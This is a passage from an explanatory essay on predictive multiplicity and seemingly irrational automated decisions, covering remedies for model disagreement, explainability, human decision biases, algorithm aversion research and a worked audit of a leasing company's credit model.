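A decision that another model would have changed doesn't necessarily wrong the person affected. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrariness is not a moral concern in itself, except in special circumstances. They object instead to the same person being excluded repeatedly. Human decision-makers have always had their own criteria, some of them arbitrary, but someone turned away by one employer could try the next. One automated system can replace thousands of these decision-makers. If many institutions use the same system, or different systems based on the same data, a person may lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

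Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer's model wrongly rejects 10% of them. That makes 500 wrongful rejections, whichever models the employers use. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is one in 100,000, so probably nobody is rejected by all five. If the employers all use the same model, they all reject the same 100 people.

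Buying from different vendors may not help much. The 78 Catalan models had different weights but usually gave the same answer, probably because they learned from the same data. If 90% of the models that employers might buy would reject an applicant, she has a 59% chance of being rejected by all five employers even if each picks its model independently. In the hiring data from pymetrics, rejections clustered on the same people, although it is unclear how much of this came from sharing a vendor.

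One objection is that a single arbitrary decision can do as much harm as many. For example, a prisoner whose parole depends on the choice of model can't apply to another prison service. Creel and Hellman could treat this as one of their special circumstances, but then whether the person has any alternative seems to matter more than how many institutions use the system.

Another objection is that if one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, the applicant has grounds to question the refusal. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes this problem, which earlier researchers called a "crisis of justifiability". Creel and Hellman could reply that a loan officer might also have decided differently on another day, and that few people would call this a wrong. But a bank can't easily rerun a loan officer's decision, whereas it can train 50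 more models and find out which applicants are affected. The bank therefore has less excuse for not checking, though this doesn't make every arbitrary refusal a wrong.

Their argument may also apply to decisions that are not statistically arbitrary. If every online shop refused credit to people who type their names in lower case, a habit that does predict unpaid bills, those people would be shut out everywhere. For them, this would be about as bad as being excluded because of a random seed, although the shops could give a reason for it.

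### What the remedies cost

Before choosing a remedy, a developer has to find out whom the disagreement affects. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel (2026) recommends reporting how strongly models conflict about individual people, as well as ambiguity across the whole dataset, and argues that this could help companies comply with the Act's provisions on accuracy. Measuring these conflicts requires training extra models, which takes little computation for a scoring system but can take a lot for a large neural network.

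Averaging the predictions of many models makes the result depend less on any one of them. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, explain why with an identity for two models that predict numbers:

average squared disagreement = 2 × (error of A + error of B − 2 × error of their average)

Error here means the average squared difference from the true outcome. If averaging two models hardly reduces the error, the models can't disagree much. A similar bound holds for stacking, which uses regression to combine k separately trained models. If two developers each build such a combination independently, their expected squared disagreement is at most four times the reduction in error that either would get by doubling k. For example, if going from 50 to 100 models lowers the error from 0.200 to 0.199, the bound is 0.004, so two combinations of 50 models would typically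 differ by no more than about 0.06. That difference may still put someone near a cut-off on different sides of it. Combining models also takes more computation and makes the result harder to explain, since prison staff can read one scoring system but not 78 at once.

A more targeted method uses the disagreement to find which model is wrong. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested an algorithm called Reconcile on five datasets, including COMPAS. Suppose one model gives a group of 200 defendants a 60% risk of reoffending and another gives them 40%. If 42% of the group reoffended, the first model's estimate is clearly too high, and the algorithm lowers that model's estimates for the group by 18 percentage points. It repeats this until the two models rarely disagree by more than a chosen amount. Each correction reduces the corrected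 model's error. In the tests, the models became almost identical. The method needs enough recorded outcomes for each group. Because it corrects group averages, it can't establish any one person's true risk.

Abstaining means that the system gives no prediction if its models disagree too much. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable, but it can leave many people without a prediction. If a system abstained whenever self-consistency fell below 0.7, it would give no prediction for about half the people in the COMPAS data. Going by the figures from Marx and colleagues, it would abstain for 44% if it did so whenever any nearly equally accurate linear model disagreed with the baseline. Abstaining also doesn't prevent mistakes that all the models share.

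A person usually has to decide the remaining cases. Human review takes time and is least reliable where the evidence is weakest, which is often where models disagree. Singh and Castillo cite research showing that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk of reoffending. Others may also disregard a reviewer's decision. According to press reports that Singh and Castillo also cite, prosecutors in Catalonia have opposed parole by quoting a high RisCanvi score that prison staff had already lowered, giving their reasons.

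If several models are equally accurate, the developer can choose the one whose error rates differ least between groups. Behzad and colleagues note that some legal scholars want to make this search a duty. It reduces accuracy only slightly, but the developer needs data on group membership and has to decide which differences matter. The benefit can also be small on new data. In the Catalan study, the search reduced the largest gap between groups to about five percentage points among people released in 2019, but the gaps for the ordinary scoring systems were already small. Cooper and colleagues found that most standard datasets for testing fairness were close to fair once they took arbitrariness into account, so a gap may partly reflect which model the developer happened to train. Even after the search, people who would get different predictions from different models still have a result that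 depends on which one the developer chose.

Singh and Castillo propose resolving disagreement in the prisoner's favour by using each person's lowest score from the 78 models. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should benefit the defendant. The table shows the results for people released in 2019.

| | Correct predictions | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
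| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Most accurate scoring systems (average) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with the most accurate scoring systems, the lowest-score rule would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about 77 more reoffenders. Part of the improvement probably comes from the training data, in which reoffending was almost twice as common as in the test data, so the models tended to predict it too often. A single model with a higher cut-off would also wrongly flag fewer people and miss more reoffenders, so the accuracy figures alone don't justify using 78 models. A better reason to use them is that no prisoner would be treated as high-risk if an equally good model did not rate them as high-risk. The rule is harder to apply to jobs or university places, because an institution can't resolve every doubt in the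 applicant's favour when it has more applicants than places.

For scarce places, an institution could choose at random which model decides each case. This would address Creel and Hellman's concern, because an applicant whom half the models favour would have an even chance each time she applied, instead of being refused everywhere. But two people with identical records could get different results on the same day only because of the draw, and Singh and Castillo cite research in which people often disliked this. In their own comparison, random selection also had lower balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders) than taking the lowest score.

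## Common causes, differences and why people see irrationality

A prisoner whose rating depends on which of two equally accurate models a prison uses could call the result irrational. So could a shopper who can't pay by invoice because she types in lower case. But a different model might change the prisoner's rating, while the shop would probably find the same pattern each time it retrained its model. The table compares all eight cases.

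| Case | Distinction | Main cause | Does it predict on new data? | Does it justify the decision? | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Asthma lowers the risk score; risk jumps at certain ages and test values | Human rules: doctors' treatment habits in the records | Yes, while treatment stays the same | Yes for an insurer's forecast, no for sending patients home | Read the model's curves and compare them with treatment records |
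| X-rays | Hospital or machine | Collection artefact | At the same hospitals, but less well elsewhere | No | Test at another hospital, balance the training data |
| Huskies | Snow in the photo | Artefact that the researchers planted | Only where wolves come with snow | No | Photos of huskies on snow and wolves without it |
| Image patterns | Details too faint to see | Real but unfamiliar signals, perhaps mixed with artefacts | Yes, but often not after blur or noise | Only for very similar images | Train on altered images with wrong labels, test on normal ones |
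| Loans | Lower-case typing | Proxy for something unrecorded | Yes | Disputed | Rescore with capitals, compare default rates |
| Job applications | Bookshelf; different scores for the same CV | Unknown for the bookshelf, probably random sampling for the scores | Nobody has shown that it does | No | Edit the background, repeat the run |
| Language models as graders | Order, length and layout of answers | Learned preferences, including for style | Order no, style sometimes | Only if readers want that style | Swap the answers, keep the content fixed |
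| Reoffending scores | Choice between equally accurate models | Chance in training and selection | Each model does about equally well | Weakly, for people the models disagree about | Train more models |

### Telling the causes apart

The same odd result can have different causes. The jumps in pneumonia risk, for example, could come from treatment rules, record-keeping or chance. An auditor can separate the causes by asking what would make the distinction disappear.

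If a jump comes from a treatment threshold, it should move when doctors move the threshold. A collection artefact should vanish when the model is trained on data gathered differently, as the hospital cue stopped helping prediction when Zech's team balanced pneumonia cases between hospitals. A proxy should lose weight once the model includes whatever it stands for. If lower-case typing predicted unpaid bills only because it went with low income, adding income to the shop's model would bring the weight on lower-case typing close to zero.

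A grader's bias toward markdown should shrink if its developers retrain it on comparisons in which people judged the same content in different layouts. Averaging many models or runs reduces chance differences. A real but unfamiliar signal should remain after all these changes, but so could an artefact, if it is common to every dataset tried so far.

A distinction that predicts well may not justify a decision. The asthma pattern has a known flaw as a guide to admission. People disagree about the lower-case pattern even though it has no known flaw, because some think a lender needs to know why it works and others don't.

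### Inscrutable models and nonintuitive rules

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two complaints about automated decisions that people often treat as one. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow a rule but can't give a sensible explanation of why it holds. To follow a model, they say, a person must at least be able to work out in their head what it will do with a given input. This gets harder when the model has many variables, or when its output follows a curve instead of a straight line, rises and then falls, or jumps suddenly.

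The furniture shop's rule about capitals is easy to follow but nonintuitive. The asthma rule was too, until doctors explained it. Networks that read X-rays and language models that grade answers are inscrutable, and finding one cue inside them often reveals a rule that is clear but nonintuitive. For example, a developer may learn that a grader gives higher scores to answers in markdown, even though there is no good reason for it. The faint image patterns are both inscrutable and nonintuitive, because people can't see them and wouldn't know why the patterns are associated with cats even if they could.

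The Catalan scoring systems are neither inscrutable nor nonintuitive, in Selbst and Barocas's terms. Prison staff can add up the points, and features such as the age at which someone began criminal activity are familiar. A prisoner could still object that an equally accurate set of points would have given him a different rating. Neither term covers that complaint, and a full explanation of the model in use wouldn't reveal the problem, because it wouldn't mention the other models.

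Selbst and Barocas argue that most explanation laws and tools deal only with inscrutability, by making the rule visible and leaving people to judge it by intuition. This works if the rule is plainly wrong, such as classifying an animal as a wolf because there is snow in the photo. But people can also come up with an intuitive story for whatever rule they are shown. Selbst and Barocas describe the experiment behind the wolf example, which used photos of huskies and wolves, as an accidental discovery, although the researchers had chosen the photos so that the model would learn this rule. They also admit in a footnote that while writing they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and they take this as a sign that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

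Intuition is less useful for judging rules that are merely strange. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the pneumonia data had linked the risk of death to skin cancer instead of asthma. A doctor could not dismiss the link as an error, but would have no ready explanation for it. They also discuss a reported finding that employees who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs. The analytics chief of the company involved suggested that choosing a browser shows that someone is an informed consumer. That may be true, but it is easy to invent a story for the opposite result, for example that people who replace the software they are given are also quick to change employers.

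Somebody has to decide whether to keep or discard a strange rule by default. Engineers who inspect a model usually keep a rule unless it is obviously flawed, while some legal scholars would discard it unless someone can explain it. Selbst and Barocas criticise both defaults for relying on intuition. The choice should probably depend on the stakes. Good predictions on new data may be enough if an odd feature is used to decide who sees an advertisement for garden chairs, but the institution should have to find out what the feature stands for if it is used to decide who leaves prison.

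### What people expect of a reason

People who call a decision irrational usually expect a reason to be causally relevant, as income is to repaying a loan and the use of capital letters is not. But Selbst and Barocas point out that real causes can be as surprising as any correlation, since mood, sleep and food all affect what people do. Proof that poor sleep causes missed payments would hardly satisfy a customer who thinks her sleep is none of the lender's business. People seem to want a familiar causal explanation, and they may also want the cause to be one that a lender can properly consider.

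People also expect similar cases to get similar treatment. A lender that marks down applications submitted after midnight can reply that it treats everyone who applies then alike. Those applicants count as similar to daytime applicants only if the time of application is irrelevant to the decision, so this objection depends on the argument about relevance.

The expectation that small differences have small effects is harder to satisfy, because any cut-off breaks it. A shop that refuses everyone with a default risk above 10% could instead hold a lottery in which the chance of approval falls evenly from 100% at a risk of 8% to zero at 12%. Customers at 9.9% and 10.1% would then have chances of 52.5% and 47.5%. But the lottery breaks another expectation, that the same application should get the same answer every time. A lender can meet both expectations when the outcome can vary by degree, as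 with an interest rate, but a parole board can only grant or refuse parole, so it has to give one up.

*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 358 people. Each read about an automated system in one of eight scenarios, such as tumour detection, tax audits or flight upgrades. Participants rated the system's fairness, learned that an equally good model would sometimes disagree with it, and rated it again. The average rating hardly changed. Agreement that the system would make good and fair decisions fell slightly, while agreement that using it was appropriate rose by about as much.

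Participants had much clearer views on what to do when two models disagree. When offered pairs of remedies, they chose a human expert 79.5% of the times it appeared and a random draw 27.9%. They usually preferred keeping the original model to a random draw, although they also disliked ignoring the disagreement. Meyer and colleagues observe that someone who meets the system only once has no mathematical reason to prefer the original model to a draw, since she can't predict the outcome of either. They suggest that people imagine dealing with the system repeatedly, or value a predictable procedure for its own sake.

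The steady fairness ratings are weak evidence that people don't mind arbitrary models. The concept is hard to grasp from a short text, and nobody told the participants that the disagreement affected a decision about them. A refused applicant who learned that another model would have accepted her might react differently.

### Surgeons, judges and round numbers

Human decisions often fail the same tests. *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues, 2020) compared patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack in the two weeks before their 80th birthday with those admitted in the two weeks after. The patients were all on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, and the data cover 2006 to 2012. Clinical guidelines gave surgeons no reason to operate less often once patients turned 80.

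| | Before the 80th birthday | After the 80th birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,426 | 5,036 |
| Had bypass surgery | 308 (7.0%) | 265 (5.3%) |
| Died within 30 days (adjusted) | 17.7% | 19.8% |

The surgery rate was about a quarter lower after the 80th birthday. The researchers found no such gap at any other birthday from the 77th to the 83rd, so gradual ageing is an unlikely explanation. They attribute the gap to left-digit bias, the tendency to see $4.99 as noticeably cheaper than $5.00. A doctor may think of one patient as being in his seventies and another, a few weeks older, as being in his eighties.

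Olenski and colleagues say they can't completely rule out other differences between the groups. The later group was 14% larger, a bigger gap than chance would normally produce between two equal periods. The recorded characteristics of the two groups were similar, but if the additional patients were unusually frail, surgery would have been less common and deaths more common in the later group even without bias. The missing operations also can't explain the whole estimated difference in deaths. Even if every patient who missed surgery had died as a result, that would add 1.7 percentage points to the death rate, compared with an estimated difference of 2.1. The uncertainty range for that estimate is 0.5 to 3.7 points, so chance may account for the rest.

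A model trained on these records to predict who gets surgery would show a drop at 80. The drop would accurately describe what surgeons did, though people might well call it a machine's irrational obsession with round numbers. No surgeon could have noticed the pattern in his own work, because it is visible only across thousands of patients.

Experts also disagree with one another about identical cases. In a 1974 study by Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge, 50 American federal judges proposed sentences for defendants described in the same files. For one extortion case, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. The judges worked from written files, and federal sentencing has changed considerably since then, so the range might be narrower today. Still, the defendant's sentence in that case would have depended heavily on which judge he got, much as a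 prisoner's rating can depend on which model a prison uses.

People can also follow spurious patterns. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes research in which human adjustments made statistical forecasts worse, mostly because the forecasters saw patterns in random variation. Other researchers dispute this explanation and blame optimism and the small changes that forecasters make so that a result is partly their own.

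### How people react when a machine is wrong

People often judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated it in five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students would do. They chose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Before choosing, some watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither.

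The model's predictions correlated more strongly with the students' actual results than the participants' own predictions did (0.53 compared with 0.16). Yet people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In three of the four experiments that tested this, even those who had seen it beat the human forecaster were less likely to choose it. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to rely on the human.

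Part of the reason may be that people expect too much of machines. In another experiment, the task was to rank the 50 American states by number of departing air passengers. Participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to get 30 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and got two. Someone who expected 30 and sees six is right to think less of the model, but it is still a mistake to switch to a forecaster who gets two.

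These experiments concern ordinary errors, but an odd reason is often one that no person would have used. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) examines errors closer to that kind. Participants watched an AI system mark people near railway tracks and rated its performance. Missing someone lowered the rating sharply, and by about 12 points more if a human would easily have spotted the person. This reaction was partly reasonable, because a system that misses an obvious person probably doesn't see as people do, so its other mistakes will be hard to anticipate.

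An error by one machine can also make people think worse of others. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found that people generalised more from an AI system's error than from a comparable human one, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) propose that people lose less trust in an algorithm after an error if they believe it can learn from its mistakes. Generalising is correct for copies of the same model, since they all share the flaw. It is less justified for unrelated systems, although models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, as the Catalan ones did.

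How harshly people judge algorithms can depend on whether they think humans or algorithms usually do the task. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) ran two studies with 1,199 people. They sometimes told participants that humans had traditionally done a task and sometimes that an algorithm had, as they explain in The Week's *As the status quo shifts we’re becoming more forgiving* (2025). Participants were clearly harsher on algorithms when humans were the norm, and the researchers present describing algorithms as the norm as a way to offset this bias.

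The average effect is also small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be less favourable than one responding to the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* summarises a review of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for a personal approach. Applicants may consider the ranking of their CVs very personal even if the recruiter doesn't. This could explain why a bookshelf seems a worse reason to the candidate than to the company that sells the software.

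### Should a machine meet a higher standard?

It may seem unfair to complain about a model whose output jumps at 67 when surgeons react to an 80th birthday and judges differ by 17 years. Rejecting the model returns the case to a person, who may be less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies on predicting health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by about 10% on average. In their own experiment with business students, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves.

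An odd rule is also easier to remove from a model than from a profession. A developer can remove a jump at 80 in an afternoon, but changing the habits of thousands of surgeons could take a generation.

The case for holding models to a higher standard also starts from the fact that they are easy to test and change. A hospital can rerun a model on the same patient with a different age, but it can't have a surgeon decide again while believing the patient is 79. Creel and Hellman object that a flaw in a widely used model can exclude the same people everywhere. A model also has access only to its training data, as Selbst and Barocas note, whereas a doctor who reads that asthma protects people from pneumonia knows enough to question the claim.

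It makes sense to set different standards for errors and for testing. A model's errors should be compared with those of whoever would otherwise decide, provided the model predicts the right outcome, which the pneumonia models did not do for admissions. A model that wrongly refuses fewer loan applicants than the loan officers did is an improvement, even if some of the reasons for its decisions are odd. An institution can reasonably demand more testing of a model than of a person, since the tests are easy to run and a single repair helps everyone. The surgeons' habit at 80 shows that people would benefit from more testing too, although it is much harder to arrange.

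### One refusal, five tests

Suppose a company leases electric bicycles and refuses anyone whose estimated default risk is above 10%. It refuses a woman whose estimated risk is 10.8%. She has a steady job and no debts, and the only unusual thing about her form is that she left the second phone number blank. An auditor with full access wants to know whether the blank caused the refusal, and whether it should have.

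The auditor first submits the same form 20 times and gets exactly 10.8% each time, so he can say that variation between runs did not cause the refusal. He does this test first because the next one compares two scores. If the scores had varied but stayed above 10% in all 20 runs, he could have said only that fewer than about 14% of runs would accept her.

He fills in a second number, leaves everything else unchanged, and the estimate falls to 5.5%. This shows that the blank box decided this case, because she would have got the bicycle if it had been filled in. It doesn't show that the company penalises blank boxes in general, so he makes the same change to 500 other forms. The estimate falls on nearly all of them. He also tries several different numbers to make sure that the model isn't reacting to particular digits.

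The auditor trains 100 new models on random resamples of the company's records. 98 of them penalise the blank box, but only 81 refuse the woman. So the penalty hardly depends on which records were sampled, but her refusal partly does. Two of these models picked at random would make the same decision about her only 69% of the time.

Like Cooper and colleagues, the auditor has counted every model the training procedure produced, whatever its accuracy. If some of the 19 models that accept her are as accurate as the original, he can add that the company could have accepted her without losing accuracy.

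In records held back from training, 6% of customers with a blank box defaulted, compared with 3% of the others. That seems to support the rule, but these records come from the same database, so the auditor also checks a sister company abroad that doesn't use the model and stores forms exactly as customers send them. There, 3.4% of 4,000 customers with a blank box defaulted, compared with 3.3% of 16,000 others. The difference is 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.6, so the pattern is absent or very weak among these customers. It could still hold at home, because customers abroad may be different.

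**The auditor asks what caused the association.** More calculation on the same records can't answer this, so he asks how the company made them. He learns that when customers pay off a lease, staff phone to offer them another, and add a second number to the file if they get one. The original forms show that half of 12,000 past customers left the box for a second number blank, and that 240 people in each half, or 4%, defaulted. Staff later added numbers for 2,000 customers who had left the box blank and paid in full, so the records now show 240 defaults among 4,000 blank boxes, or 6%, and 240 among 8,000 completed ones, or 3%.

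The distinction is an artefact of how the data was collected and gives the company no reason to refuse anybody. The model had learned to recognise customers who had already paid. The company would have to retrain it on the original forms and score the woman again to find out whether she should get her bicycle.

Other results would have allowed other conclusions:

| Test | A different result | What the auditor could say |
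|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Scores fall on both sides of 10% | Her refusal depended partly on a random draw |
| Change the detail | She is still refused | The blank box alone did not decide her case |
| Retrain | Only half of the models penalise the box | The penalty is largely an accident of training |
| Test on outside data | Blank boxes go with twice as many defaults there too | The pattern holds beyond the company's own records |
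| Ask for the cause | Customers with one number miss payment reminders | The signal is real, and sending reminders by email might remove it |
| Ask for the cause | Most customers with one number are recent immigrants | The box is a proxy, and using it may be unlawful discrimination |

The first four tests could give the same results for the last two rows. An auditor who went no further than the outside data could describe both only as patterns that predict default.

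Few outsiders can find the cause, because that requires the company's records or its staff. An applicant might manage the first two tests if the company lets her resubmit the form, but retraining requires the company's data. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document their choices, including what they set out to predict, how they collected the data, which options they rejected and why, and how staff use the score. A company could publish this as an impact statement before using the model, or keep it in case a court or an auditor demands it. In the bicycle case, a one-line note that staff edit the phone numbers after a lease ends would have been enough to raise the suspicion before the model refused anyone.
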